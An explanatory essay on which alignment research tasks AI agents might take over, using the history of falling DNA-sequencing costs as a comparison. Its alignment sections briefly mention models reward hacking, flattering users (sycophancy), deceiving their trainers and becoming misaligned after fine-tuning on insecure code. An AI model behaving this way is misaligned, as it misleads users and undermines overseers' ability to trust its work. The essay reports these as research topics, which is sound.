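# What alignment researchers would turn to if AI did the routine work, with genomics after cheap sequencing as the test case

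## Routine alignment research and DNA sequencing, explained

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and of finding out whether they do. A company can read a new model's answers and try it in thousands of invented situations, but it cannot safely give the model real power to see how it behaves. So researchers rely on partial evidence from honesty tests, attempts to provoke bad behavior, and measurements of the activity inside the model.

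Alignment researchers spend most of their hours on the same work as other machine-learning researchers. They write code, train models, run tests and puzzle over the results. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps, now do a growing share of this work. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results. If agents keep improving, researchers will have the hours they now spend on well-defined tasks for other work. Genomics, the study of complete sets of DNA, has already been through a similar change. Reading DNA was once most of the work, and then it became cheap.

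### One alignment study, in order

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) takes up an old worry in the field. Two members of the team, which works at the AI company Anthropic, spent a week on the problem before the team handed it to AI agents. That week is a fair picture of ordinary alignment research.

People train today's models partly by judging their answers. Once a model is better at a task than its judges, some of their judgments will be wrong, and the model may learn those mistakes. Can a weak supervisor still bring out everything a stronger model can do?

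This is hard to test directly because people cannot grade answers that are beyond them. The researchers therefore had a small language model stand in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the smarter AI. They picked two models from the Qwen family, with half a billion and four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), because the gap in ability was wide, the small model did better than chance, and each training run took under two hours. The main task was to say which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The other two tasks were to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones in mathematics and in programming.

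Next they needed a measure. They used the "performance gap recovered":

(score of the student after weak supervision − score of the weak teacher) ÷ (score of the student after training on correct answers − score of the weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% right, and the student would get 80% right if it trained on correct answers. A student that reaches 65% after training on the weak teacher's answers has recovered a quarter of the gap, for a score of 0.25. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's errors did not lower the student's accuracy.

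The two researchers then wrote the code and ran the experiments, which is the part of the work that takes the most time. They adapted four methods from earlier papers. The simplest trains the strong model on all of the weak model's labels. Another uses only the labels on which the weak model was confident. A third tries to elicit the strong model's own answers without labels, and a fourth trains the strong model to write critiques that help the weak model. They tuned these methods for seven days, and the best result was 0.23.

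Analysis and checking overlapped with all this. The team scored every method on test items kept out of training. Some came from the same collections as the training data and some from different ones, because a method can do well by picking up the quirks of one collection. The team also looked for shortcuts. If most solutions to the hard programming problems had been wrong, a model could have scored well by guessing from difficulty alone, so the team balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty. Much of checking is looking for reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

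Last, somebody has to judge what the score means for other models. More runs on the same data won't show whether a half-billion-parameter model supervising a four-billion-parameter one is a good stand-in for a person supervising a future AI system. Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using its developer's own training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that the method is sound and that they questioned the model too crudely. That may well be right, but it is a judgment that the score alone can't confirm.

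Routine alignment research is the middle of this sequence: writing the code, running and tuning the methods, doing the first analysis, and doing the checks that repeat the same test on other data. By that stage someone has already chosen the question and the measure, so whoever does the work can tell whether it is going well. Routine work can still be hard (0.23 after a week is a low result). Choosing the worry, the stand-in and the measure is not routine, and neither is the judgment at the end.

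Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, draw the line in nearly the same place. They worked on ten known faults of language models, including sycophancy, which they define as deferring to a user's stated belief over the truth. Each fault already had benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for training methods that improve the scores, and people refine what the agents find.

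Tasks that look easy to hand over can still require judgment, though. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teaming, in which a tester tries to provoke a model into misbehaving, involves many small decisions. The tester must decide which behaviors to look for, how to build the test situation, how to interpret what the model did, and how to present the result. Each decision is minor, but together they affect whether the experiment shows anything.

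### Tasks with a score and tasks without one

Wen and colleagues call their problem outcome-gradable, meaning that a computer can calculate a number that measures success. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such work "number go up". Wen and colleagues add that most alignment research is not outcome-gradable.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute place tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. For example, nobody can write down the exact rule for whether a photograph shows a bus, but people judge it well, and a model can learn from their judgments.

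A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgment is systematically flawed. The most important example for alignment is deciding what test results imply about how a new model will behave in use. Each test is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a property nobody can measure directly, and someone must decide how good a stand-in it is.

The word "systematically" matters in that definition because a second and third reviewer would catch most random errors, but reviewers who share a blind spot all pass the same mistake. A model that learns from their approval then learns to produce that kind of mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, most of whom accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. It took the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 to make them drop the idea.

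Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the error. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment can count on the same correction. They expect the research to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely a new AI system is to be dangerous. If that assessment is too optimistic, people may not find out until a dangerous system is already in use. They grant that misbehavior in current models is often easy to catch, but they worry about models more capable than the people checking them.

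Carlsmith also divides the field by how researchers can check a piece of work. Empirical alignment research means designing and running experiments once one has some idea of the aim. He cites the finding by Betley and colleagues that language models fine-tuned on insecure computer code became misaligned in other ways too. People can disagree about what that result means, but further experiments can settle some of the disagreement. Conceptual alignment research means working out what to aim for, why systems might fail, and what would count as success. Carlsmith's examples include the first proposals for having two AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, and attempts to define formally what an agent is. Other researchers can evaluate such work only by thinking and arguing about it, because there is no experiment to run or proof to check.

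The distinction doesn't depend on how much thought the work takes. Relativity was an enormous conceptual achievement, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research in his sense because it made predictions that astronomers could test. Work can also move from one category to the other. Ideas about AI systems that deceive their trainers were pure argument for years, and researchers now test some of them on real models.

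The two distinctions do not match exactly. The core of an empirical study such as the one on weak supervision can be graded by its outcome, but the last step is hard to supervise. Carlsmith regards a safety assessment as at least partly conceptual even if all its evidence comes from experiments, because someone has to fit that evidence together.

### Where the plan to automate alignment research came from

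The plan predates any system able to carry it out. In March 2022 Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment in his newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. The software industry uses the term for the simplest version of a product that is worth having. Leike argued that instead of solving the whole problem themselves, people could build an AI system just capable and trustworthy enough to do alignment research, and let it help with the rest. He also had a practical reason for the proposal, which was that the field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and such a system would let an organization get research done by spending money on computing.

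That August the idea became company strategy in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They also predicted that human researchers would spend more and more of their effort reviewing alignment research by AI systems and less of it producing their own. The prediction rests on their stated belief that judging alignment research is much easier than doing it. That is plainly true of outcome-gradable work, which a computer judges, but Bowkis and colleagues dispute it for hard-to-supervise work. Leike, Schulman and Wu also acknowledged that the least capable model that could help might already be too dangerous to use.

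In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team for this under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team's goal, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the company would then run at great scale. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people, and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

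The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Kahn (2024), citing half a dozen unnamed sources, reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received the promised computing power and that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind". According to Quartz, OpenAI said other research groups would absorb the work. Fortune (2024) listed Schulman, Wu, Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner among the others who left that summer.

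So the program failed as an organization, reportedly because of resources and company politics. Those reasons are weak evidence about whether the idea was sound, and researchers kept working on it. In December 2023 the team had published experiments, with Burns as first author, on whether a weak model can supervise a strong one, and Wen and colleagues took their problem and measure from that paper. Leike and Kirchner were also co-authors on the 2026 study. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its agents still perform unevenly. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks of one kind.

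### What sequencing is, and why it was once most of the work

DNA is a long chain made from four kinds of chemical units, which geneticists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A human genome has about three billion of these units, and sequencing means reading their order.

Sequencing machines in the 1990s could not read a whole chromosome from end to end, so laboratories broke the DNA into fragments, read each one, and used computers to fit the overlapping pieces together. To read a fragment, they made many copies that stopped at different points, sorted the copies by length, and noted the last letter of each. At first they sorted the copies in slabs of gel. During the Human Genome Project, the international effort that published a draft human sequence in 2001, machines with thin tubes called capillaries replaced the slabs and produced cheaper and better data. From about 2006, new instruments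 read millions of short fragments in parallel.

The draft also changed the task by giving geneticists a reference genome, a standard human sequence to compare any person's DNA against. With a reference, a computer can find where each fragment of a new genome belongs instead of assembling the genome from scratch. It then lists the variants, the places where this person's DNA differs from the standard.

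Before then, reading DNA took most of the money and organization. In *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand describe the period from inside the US National Human Genome Research Institute, which paid for much of the work. They estimate that the Human Genome Project cost over $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, but warn that the total depends on what one counts, since the project also paid for practice runs on bacteria, yeast, a worm and a fly. Even after 2001, the institute had to fund large, permanent sequencing centers, because only large centers could keep bringing the cost down. Meanwhile, new uses for the machines came increasingly from outside those centers, from what Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand call "investigators with important questions but no data".

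Sequencing suited machines because the task stayed the same from one genome to the next and workers could check the results by repetition. For the first human assemblies, the capillary machines read each stretch about seven times on average, so a misread letter would usually differ from the other readings. The price of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $525 in 2022. That price covers everything from preparing the sample to releasing the data, but not working out what the data mean.

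Alignment research is less uniform than DNA sequencing. A computer can score some parts of it thousands of times a day, but experts have disagreed for years about others. Which of its tasks are like sequencing, and what would researchers do once AI did them?

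## The questions geneticists asked as sequencing got cheaper

Genomics makes a good test case because the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked the price of sequencing as it fell. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, by Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, describes what geneticists did at each price. In its account, geneticists rarely waited for a project to become affordable. They did a partial version they could already afford, and whatever it missed often became the next question.

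### The price of a genome

NHGRI compares its genome prices with a line based on Moore's law, the long-running trend for computing power to double about every two years. The line shows what a genome would have cost if its price had halved every two years, which would be excellent progress in most industries.

| Date | Price of a human genome | Price on the Moore's-law line |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million | $95.3 million |
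| October 2007 | $7.1 million | $11.9 million |
| October 2008 | $343,000 | $8.4 million |
| October 2011 | $7,700 | $3.0 million |
| July 2015 | $1,400 | $812,000 |
| May 2022 | $525 | $78,000 |

For six years the price of sequencing a genome fell only a little faster than Moore's law would predict. Then the sequencing centers switched to next-generation machines, and the price series uses the costs of those machines from January 2008. A genome became about twenty times cheaper within a year, and over forty times cheaper again in the next three. The decline then slowed, and a genome still cost $4,200 in April 2015. By July it cost $1,400, thanks to a new Illumina system that ran many instruments in parallel. Since then the price has fallen more slowly than Moore's law would predict.

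These sums are estimates, not amounts anyone paid for a genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio (2026), in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, explain that the institute calculated them from the cost of a million letters of raw sequence, whatever species the letters came from. In October 2005 a million letters cost $767. A human genome has 3,000 million letters, and with the machines of the time a center had to read each one about six times to get a usable result. So the estimate was 767 × 3,000 × 6, or about $13.8 million. The centers were sequencing other species that quarter. The dog genome, which is similar in length to the human one and came out the same year, cost about $30 million over the whole project.

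The newer machines read much shorter fragments, so the institute assumes each letter is read thirty times instead of six. The price of a genome in the table therefore fell less than the price of a letter of raw sequence. Between 2001 and 2022, a genome became about 180,000 times cheaper and a letter about 900,000 times cheaper.

The figures on NHGRI's page stop in 2022, and later prices come from companies with a commercial interest in sequencing. Illumina (2025) gave a price of around $200 in August 2025. In October 2026 its competitor Ultima Genomics (2026) announced a machine upgrade that it said would make a "$60 genome" possible. Such prices may leave out things that NHGRI counted, such as labor, overhead and a share of the machine. The University of Michigan's *Advanced Genomics Core Among First to Launch Ultima Genomics UG 100* gives a cost of about $100 per genome on an earlier Ultima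 machine, but that covers only the chemicals. Members of the public pay more. Human Longevity (2026) began selling a clinical-grade genome to anyone for $599 in August 2026.

### One genome, then 270 people

The Human Genome Project produced one composite human sequence. In *NHGRI Genetic Variation Program*, Brooks (2026), who ran the institute's work on human variation, writes that the sequence was ultimately based on DNA from nine people, with about 70% from a single donor.

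Geneticists at this stage asked basic questions: how many genes there are, how to find them in the sequence, and how a genome is laid out. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand call these questions "rather poorly formed", because people knew so little about genomes. They also recall that most of the questions in the 2001 paper on the draft sequence had not been reasons for funding the project. Individual scientists had been pursuing them independently, and joined the sequencing centers late in the project to work out the paper's main themes.

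The later projects all depended on having a first sequence. *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* (Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson, 2026) reports that some biologists had wrongly expected even a finished sequence to add little to their own research.

One genome can't show how people differ, though, and those differences might explain why one person gets a disease and another doesn't. The International HapMap Project, launched in 2002, set out to map the common variants, those where the rarer letter makes up at least 5% of the copies in a population.

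Sequencing everyone in full would have been too expensive. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put the cost of over 250 genomes at "upwards of $2.5B", or $10 million each. That is low by the institute's own price series. At the September 2002 price of $61 million per genome, 250 genomes would have cost more than $15 billion. At the price in October 2005, when the first HapMap results appeared, they would still have cost about $3.5 billion, more than the whole Human Genome Project.

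The project got around this by using the way people inherit DNA. Chromosomes pass down in long stretches, so neighboring variants tend to be inherited together. A stretch with ten places where the letter can be one of two has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, but in much of the genome geneticists found only a handful in real people. They could therefore check one or two well-chosen places and infer most of the others.

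The HapMap teams therefore sequenced selected parts of the genome to find variants, then genotyped a larger group of people only at the places where variants were known. Genotyping shows which letter a person has at a given position and is far cheaper than sequencing. The teams genotyped 270 people: 30 American families of three with European ancestry, 30 Yoruba families of three from Nigeria, 45 individuals from Japan and 45 from China. The first published map covered a million places, which required 270 million readings. Sequencing all 270 people, with six readings of every letter, would have required nearly five trillion.

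Finding the variants in the first place still took a lot of sequencing, so falling prices helped the shortcut too. But the shortcut saved far more than the price drop of those years did.

Researchers used the map to answer some long-standing questions about human variation, and found, for example, that two copies of the genome differ at about three million places. The map had a larger effect on how they searched for the causes of disease. Companies used it to design chips that test a person's DNA at tens of thousands of places, and later at nearly two million for about $50 a sample. With these chips, researchers could compare people with and without a disease across the whole genome, in what is called a genome-wide association study. Earlier studies had to start from a gene that researchers already suspected.

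These studies have linked over 70,000 variants to human traits and diseases. Brooks writes that the field had not predicted many of the regions the studies found, and that most of the regions lie outside the protein-coding parts of the genome. This raised the question of how a change outside any gene alters someone's risk of disease. Few people had reason to ask that about particular diseases while they were testing one suspected gene at a time.

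### Other species and rarer variants

During most of the 2000s NHGRI's centers mainly sequenced other species. Human DNA became the larger part of their output only in 2009.

Around 2002, sequencing a mammal's genome cost tens of millions of dollars. The institute mostly chose animals that laboratories already worked with, such as the mouse and the rat, because their value to medical research could justify the expense. In 2001, however, it invited proposals to sequence a second species of fruit fly, almost entirely to compare it with the first. It could afford this because a fruit fly's genome is about a twentieth as long as that of most vertebrates, and the expected cost was $5 million.

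For many mammals, the centers settled for reading each letter of the genome about twice on average. These genomes were poor but good enough for some comparisons, and the centers improved them once the price had dropped. They completed more than 250 projects of this kind.

Evolution tends to preserve DNA that does something useful, so a stretch that is nearly the same in a human, a dog and a chicken probably has a function, even if nobody knows what the function is. Geneticists could then ask how many species they would have to compare, and how distantly related those species should be, to find every preserved stretch above a certain length. They needed the answer to label the working parts of the human genome.

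Other questions were about evolution. Plants, fungi and animals became multicellular separately, so did the same genes make it possible each time? Which genes build the flagellum, the whip-like tail that some cells use to swim? With enough genomes, geneticists can look for genes found in every species with a flagellum and in no species without one.

As the Broad Institute's *1000 Genomes* explains, HapMap covered only common variants, and only changes of a single letter. Many researchers wanted the rarer variants too, but a chip can't find a variant that its designers don't know about, so finding them meant sequencing a lot of people.

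The institute discussed the idea for more than a year before agreeing. Some objected that the samples would come with no medical information about the donors, and some advisers thought the results would not be worth the money. When the 1000 Genomes Project began in 2008, a genome cost between $250,000 and $500,000, so sequencing a thousand of them, with each letter read thirty times, would have cost at least $250 million.

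The teams again saved money by reading most genomes thinly. This left many letters in any one person's DNA uncertain, so the teams used other people who shared the same stretch of DNA to settle them. They counted a variant only if it appeared in at least two people. They also read the exome more thoroughly. The exome is the part of the genome that codes for proteins. It makes up less than 5% of the whole and cost about a third as much to sequence.

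By October 2010 the pilot stage had produced a map containing about 95% of the genetic variation in any person, according to NHGRI's *1000 Genomes Project publishes analysis of completed pilot phase* (2010). The full project covered 2,504 people from 26 populations and found 88 million variants. In 2019 the institute had the samples sequenced again, more thoroughly, which raised the count to 117 million. The new sequencing cost about $3 million for two thousand genomes, compared with nearly $700 million at the October 2008 price.

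Most of the questions here, such as how populations differ and where natural selection has acted on the genome, carried on from HapMap. The project also gave geneticists reason to ask how many damaged genes an average person carries and how fast new mutations arise.

### Tumors

Long before anyone sequenced a tumor, biologists knew that cancer is a disease of altered DNA, but they lacked a full list of the alterations. Making that list requires sequencing two genomes per patient, one from the tumor and one from healthy tissue, because the tumor's changes show up only when the two are compared.

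Plutynski (2026), a philosopher of science, interviewed several of the scientists involved for *The Cancer Genome Atlas Project*. The work started with a pilot study of 188 people with lung cancer. Sequencing full genomes was far too expensive, so the team listed 623 genes that might be involved. They had to copy and read each gene in about ten pieces, in both tumor and healthy tissue from each patient, which came to over two million pieces. The study took four to five years.

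The Cancer Genome Atlas began with a $100 million pilot in 2006. For its first cancer, a brain tumor called glioblastoma, its teams sequenced a list of selected genes. As prices fell, they moved to whole exomes, which cost a fifth or less of the price of a whole genome. By 2016 they had covered 33 types of cancer with over 11,000 samples.

A study of 623 suspected genes cannot identify cancer genes outside that list or show how many mutations a tumor has in total. The total surprised researchers, who had expected about five to eight important mutations per cancer. They called these mutations drivers, because they help the cancer grow, and called the harmless ones passengers. When Timothy Ley's group at Washington University sequenced its second leukemia genome, they found more than 500 mutations that were present in every cell of the tumor.

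Ley saw three possible explanations for this. Perhaps one cell had acquired hundreds of mutations in a single catastrophe. Perhaps leukemia really took 500 steps, but then it was hard to see how anyone ever got it. Or perhaps nearly all the mutations were harmless, and a blood stem cell had picked them up over the years before the cancer began and passed them on to all its descendants. Ley thinks the last explanation is probably right. His group later showed that the number of such mutations rises steadily with age, so it can serve as a kind of clock.

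Geneticists had a related problem when they searched for drivers in other cancers. They usually looked for genes mutated in more tumors than expected by chance. The list of apparent drivers kept growing as they added samples, even though more samples should have made the test more reliable. In a set of 178 lung tumors, the list reached 450 genes, including some with no plausible connection to cancer, such as genes for smell receptors and muscle proteins.

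The expected rate was wrong because analysts had assumed an average mutation rate, when the rate varies between genes, patients and types of cancer. Suppose the average implies that a gene will be mutated by chance in 5% of tumors, but the gene is very long and the true rate is 8%. In 100 tumors the analyst sees 8 mutated where 5 were expected, which could easily be luck. In 1,000 tumors the analyst sees 80 where 50 were expected, so the larger sample makes the analyst more confident in the wrong conclusion that the gene is a driver.

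So researchers had to ask how mutation rates vary across tumors and along the genome, and they could answer only by sequencing many tumors. At the start, they didn't even know how many patients they needed. Ley's group calculated from its first 24 leukemia genomes that 200 would be enough to find 95% of the mutations that occur in at least one patient in twenty.

The new machines also let researchers ask how a tumor changes. The machines read each position in the genome so many times that the share of reads with a given mutation roughly reflects how common that mutation is in the sample. Researchers could therefore identify families of cells within one tumor and ask which spread to other organs or survive treatment. They could also ask whether lung cancers in smokers have a different pattern of mutations from those in people who never smoked.

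### Inherited and common diseases

Some diseases, such as cystic fibrosis, come from a severe fault in a single gene. In the mid-2000s, geneticists looking for these faults could read only small pieces of the genome. They chose genes already known to be involved, regions that family studies had linked to the disease, or the genes on the X chromosome when the pattern of inheritance suggested the fault was there.

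Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand date the change to 2010, when a paper showed that comparing the exomes of a few patients with those of unaffected people could identify the responsible gene. A few patients are enough because almost all of them have the fault and almost none of their healthy relatives do. NHGRI then funded centers to look for the causes of as many of these diseases as possible.

This made it reasonable to ask whether every human gene has an associated disease, and how often one person has two such diseases at once. Geneticists also asked how often people carry a mutation expected to make them ill and yet are healthy. They had seen this in laboratory animals but thought it was rare in humans.

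Heart disease, diabetes and schizophrenia are harder because dozens or hundreds of variants contribute, mostly with small effects, and different patients have different combinations. Chips had found many of the common variants, but those did not account for all of the disease in the population. Sequencing could find rare variants that the chips missed, but it cost up to twenty times as much per person.

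It also needed enormous numbers of people. Any two unrelated people differ at around three million places in the genome, and almost none of those differences are related to the disease, so a small effect is hard to detect. Two programs at the US National Institutes of Health set out to sequence 300,000 whole genomes and 250,000 exomes between them. The whole genomes would cost $300 million at $1,000 each, compared with over $2 trillion at the October 2007 price.

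With data on this scale, researchers began to compare the architecture of diseases, meaning how many variants are involved, how common they are and how strong their effects are. They ask why one disease has a few strong variants and another has hundreds of weak ones, and what part natural selection played. They also have thousands of variants that are more common in patients, but often can't tell which ones do the harm. Much of the field's later effort went into working that out.

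The centers' output by type of project, given in Wetterstrand and LoTempio's chapter on the cost curve, is a rough measure of how far the work shifted. In the first quarter of 2009, 31% of the DNA the centers sequenced was for the genomes of other species, 40% was for cancer, and the share for human diseases other than cancer rounded to zero. In the second half of 2015, more than 90% was for those other diseases. The percentages measure how much DNA was sequenced rather than what geneticists were asking, and the institute's managers had a large say in what the centers worked on, but the figures don't depend on anyone's memory of what seemed interesting at the time.

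### How many of the questions were new

At nearly every price Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand add the same qualification, which is that many of the questions were not entirely new.

Some were old questions that people could finally afford to answer once sequencing got cheaper. Well before the draft sequence gave an approximate number, biologists had wanted to know how many genes humans have. Doctors had always wanted to know what caused particular inherited diseases.

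A larger group of questions were more precise versions of old ones. Population geneticists had studied natural selection for decades with a few proteins and genetic markers. With whole genomes from many people, they could ask which regions across the whole genome show signs of recent selection. Cancer researchers had asked which mutations cause the disease, and they could now ask narrower questions about how these driver mutations are distributed among patients and whether different ones disrupt the same process in the cell. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put most of the questions about common disease in this group, as either newly formed or refined versions of older ones.

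Other questions came out of the data, so nobody seems to have asked them beforehand. The clearest example is the 500 mutations in a leukemia genome, which needed no explanation until Ley's group saw them. Another is how much mutation rates differ between tumors, which became an urgent question only when the lists of driver genes stopped making sense.

Plutynski doubts that this variety should have surprised anyone. In the 1970s and earlier, several cancer researchers had described a tumor as an evolving population of cells, and anyone who took that seriously would have expected a lot of variation. Developmental biologists also knew that cells in different tissues divide at different rates. She thinks the sequencing teams didn't expect the variety because they were thinking only about driver genes. If she is right, some questions that were new to genomics were already familiar in neighboring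 fields.

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand list examples without counting them, so we can't calculate what percentage of questions falls into each of the three groups. Their examples suggest that sharpened old questions outnumber new ones. If alignment research followed the same course, most of the questions it moved to would already exist in a cruder form, perhaps in a neighboring field.

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand also recall a now-familiar fear from the early days of genomics. Molecular biologists used to contrast genomics, which gathered data, with proper science, which tested hypotheses. One critic told one of them that the big projects would make students and young researchers "stupid", because they would collect data and never analyze it. For a time, large centers did produce the data while other people waited to use it. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand expect cheap sequencing to end this division,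 since a laboratory that can order its own data can alternate between gathering it and testing ideas.

### What the price leaves out

Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand acknowledge that they work for NHGRI, write from their own experience of its programs since 1997, and may have missed important outside views. Brooks also worked there, so much of this history comes from people who helped run the programs. Plutynski did not, and her interviews support their account of cancer but suggest that the researchers had less foresight.

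Selection is also a problem. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand set out to describe prominent examples in which the link between price and questions is easy to see, so they would leave out projects that became affordable and led nowhere. Their history is good evidence that cheaper sequencing can change what people ask, but weaker evidence about how often it does.

They acknowledge that price doesn't explain everything, because the quality of the data mattered too. Their example is structural variation, in which long stretches of DNA are missing, repeated, reversed or moved. Single-letter changes are far more numerous, but Brooks points out that the large changes, together with small insertions and deletions, account for more of the variable DNA in the genome.

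Cheaper sequencing made large structural changes in DNA harder to study. In 2004 geneticists could already study them, because capillary machines read 500 to 600 letters at a time and laboratories worked with long pieces of DNA whose place in the genome they knew. But studying many people this way was too expensive. Next-generation machines brought the price down, but they read only 75 to 150 letters at a time. If someone has an extra copy of a long stretch, the fragments from both copies look the same, and a computer that matches them to the reference genome puts them all in one place. If a stretch is turned around, only the few fragments that cross its ends look odd.

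The loss was serious in cancer, where large rearrangements are common. The Cancer Genome Atlas had to look for some of them in other kinds of data, because the most efficient sequencing of the time largely missed them. Brooks says that in human genetics generally, single-letter variants got most of the early attention because they were easier to detect. Structural variants have since been found to have larger effects than their number suggests.

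Dissatisfaction with short fragments encouraged companies to develop machines that read much longer ones. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put the cost of a high-quality genome sequence made this way at about $20,000, down from around $1 million five years earlier. That is still far above the headline price, but the drop has made structural variation practical to study again.

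## Where the work, money and jobs in genomics went

Once sequencing was cheap, some other part of a genomics project had to be the slow and expensive one. Geneticists guessed which part it would be well before the price stopped falling, and some of their guesses are specific enough to check.

### Two early warnings

In late 2010, sequencing a genome cost about $29,000. A geneticist at Washington University in St. Louis had just helped organize a meeting on personal genomes, where several speakers described finding the cause of a patient's illness in the patient's DNA. She noticed that each case had required a large team: computational biologists, geneticists, pathologists, doctors who knew the disease well, research nurses, genetic counselors and computer support staff. Cheaper sequencing machines wouldn't reduce the cost of these specialists, and she wondered how hospitals could assemble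 such a team for every patient. Her concern became famous as "the $1000 genome and the $100,000 analysis", although she had not calculated the $100,000 figure.

The next year a group at Yale University estimated the cost of each step for one genome. Sequencing came to about $6,500. The computing that followed added about $40 to store the data and match the fragments to the reference genome, and at most $75 more to list the variants. The group allowed several months and more than $100,000 for working out what the variants meant. They expected interpretation to become a major expense. They also expected sample collection to take a larger share of spending, because researchers were moving from cells that grow easily in a dish to tissue from patients.

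Others thought $100,000 was far too high. The blogger ddgenome (2010), in *the cost of doing sequencing*, had put routine analysis at about $2,300 per genome, nearly half of it for disk space. That was a tenth of the cost of producing the data. Two years later, in *congratulations on reaching the 1000 genome*, ddgenome (2012) argued that people who quoted the larger figure were confusing research with clinical work. Cancer researchers are trying to learn something new, which can take any amount of time, whereas hospital laboratories mostly look for things already known from research.

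### Storage and computing, from about 2008

The first shortage was of storage. Disk prices were falling at roughly the pace of Moore's law, but from 2008 the cost of sequencing fell much faster, so laboratories could afford to produce more data than they could afford to keep. In 2011 the matched fragments of one genome took up about 300 gigabytes, and copying them over an ordinary university connection took more than eight hours. The Yale group pointed out that if a sample was easy to replace, sequencing it again could be cheaper than storing the result.

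In *The real cost of sequencing*, Muir, Li and colleagues (2016) traced the growth of the main public archive for sequencing data. The archive opened in 2007 and held almost four million billion letters by the time they wrote, enough for more than 40,000 human genomes with each letter read thirty times.

*The $1000 Genome* (Lockwood 2014) gives storage figures for a project that analyzed 438 genomes. At its peak the project filled 330 terabytes, which took about $100,000 of hardware. About 230 terabytes of that were intermediate files that the programs wrote on the way to the final result. Storage was a serious nuisance for whoever ran the computers, but the hardware came to only about $230 per genome, at a time when sequencing one cost between $4,000 and $6,000.

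Engineers then solved much of the problem. According to Muir and colleagues, programs for matching fragments to a reference became faster at about the rate of Moore's law over forty years. Laboratories began renting computers from cloud companies instead of buying their own, although many universities discouraged this by charging overhead on rented computers but not on purchased ones. *Biological data sciences in genome research* (2015) gives another reason for the move. A program may be a few megabytes and a large collection of genomes a billion times that, so it makes more sense to send the program to the data.

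Laboratories also stopped keeping all their data. A hospital laboratory in Oxford planned to archive only the list of variants, which took a little over a gigabyte per case. Keeping the matched fragments too would have taken 150 gigabytes. Archiving made up less than 1% of the laboratory's costs in 2016, and keeping the fragments would have raised its total costs by only 2%.

### What analysis cost in hospitals

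*The complete costs of genome sequencing* (Schwarze, Buchanan and colleagues, 2019) priced every step at that Oxford laboratory, which handled about 400 samples a year. A cancer case involved two genomes and a rare-disease case usually three, from the patient and both parents.

| Step | Cancer case | Rare-disease case |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving samples and extracting DNA | £113 (2%) | £99 (2%) |
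| Preparing the DNA for the machine | £269 (5%) | £393 (7%) |
| Sequencing | £4,352 (76%) | £4,659 (79%) |
| Computer analysis and interpretation | £676 (12%) | £429 (7%) |
| Reporting to the doctor | £257 (5%) | £248 (4%) |
| Archiving | £34 (under 1%) | £46 (under 1%) |

With overheads, a cancer case cost £6,841 and a rare-disease case £7,050. Both costs are much closer to the blogger's figure, a tenth of $100,000, than to the full $100,000. Analysis and interpretation took a scientist about 15 hours for a cancer case and 12 for a rare-disease case.

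It took so little time because the laboratory ran a standard program that looked for variants in genes already linked to the patient's condition. The Washington University geneticist had recommended developing such programs, and they seem to have solved the problem she warned about. Much of what had taken a large team in 2010 was routine a few years later. Some alignment work that now seems to require expert judgment may become routine too.

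However, the program could not find a cause that nobody had discovered yet. When it found nothing in the known genes, scientists searched the rest of the patient's genome. Schwarze and colleagues left this search out of their main cost estimate for rare diseases. Including two to five hours of searching raised the cost by 8%. They didn't price the hardest cases, in which scientists may have to run laboratory experiments to confirm a new cause.

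Other hospitals report different proportions. In Scotland, *Continuing the sequence* puts sequencing at 46% of the £6,625 cost of testing a patient and both parents, and data analysis at 25%. In a French laboratory that sequenced exomes, staff accounted for 51% of the cost and supplies for 27%, according to *Cost of exome analysis in patients with intellectual disability*. An earlier French study of cancer patients put staff at 15% and supplies at 62%. Some of the difference between the French studies may come from how they calculated staff costs, since one team timed its staff at each step and the other divided up the annual wage bill.

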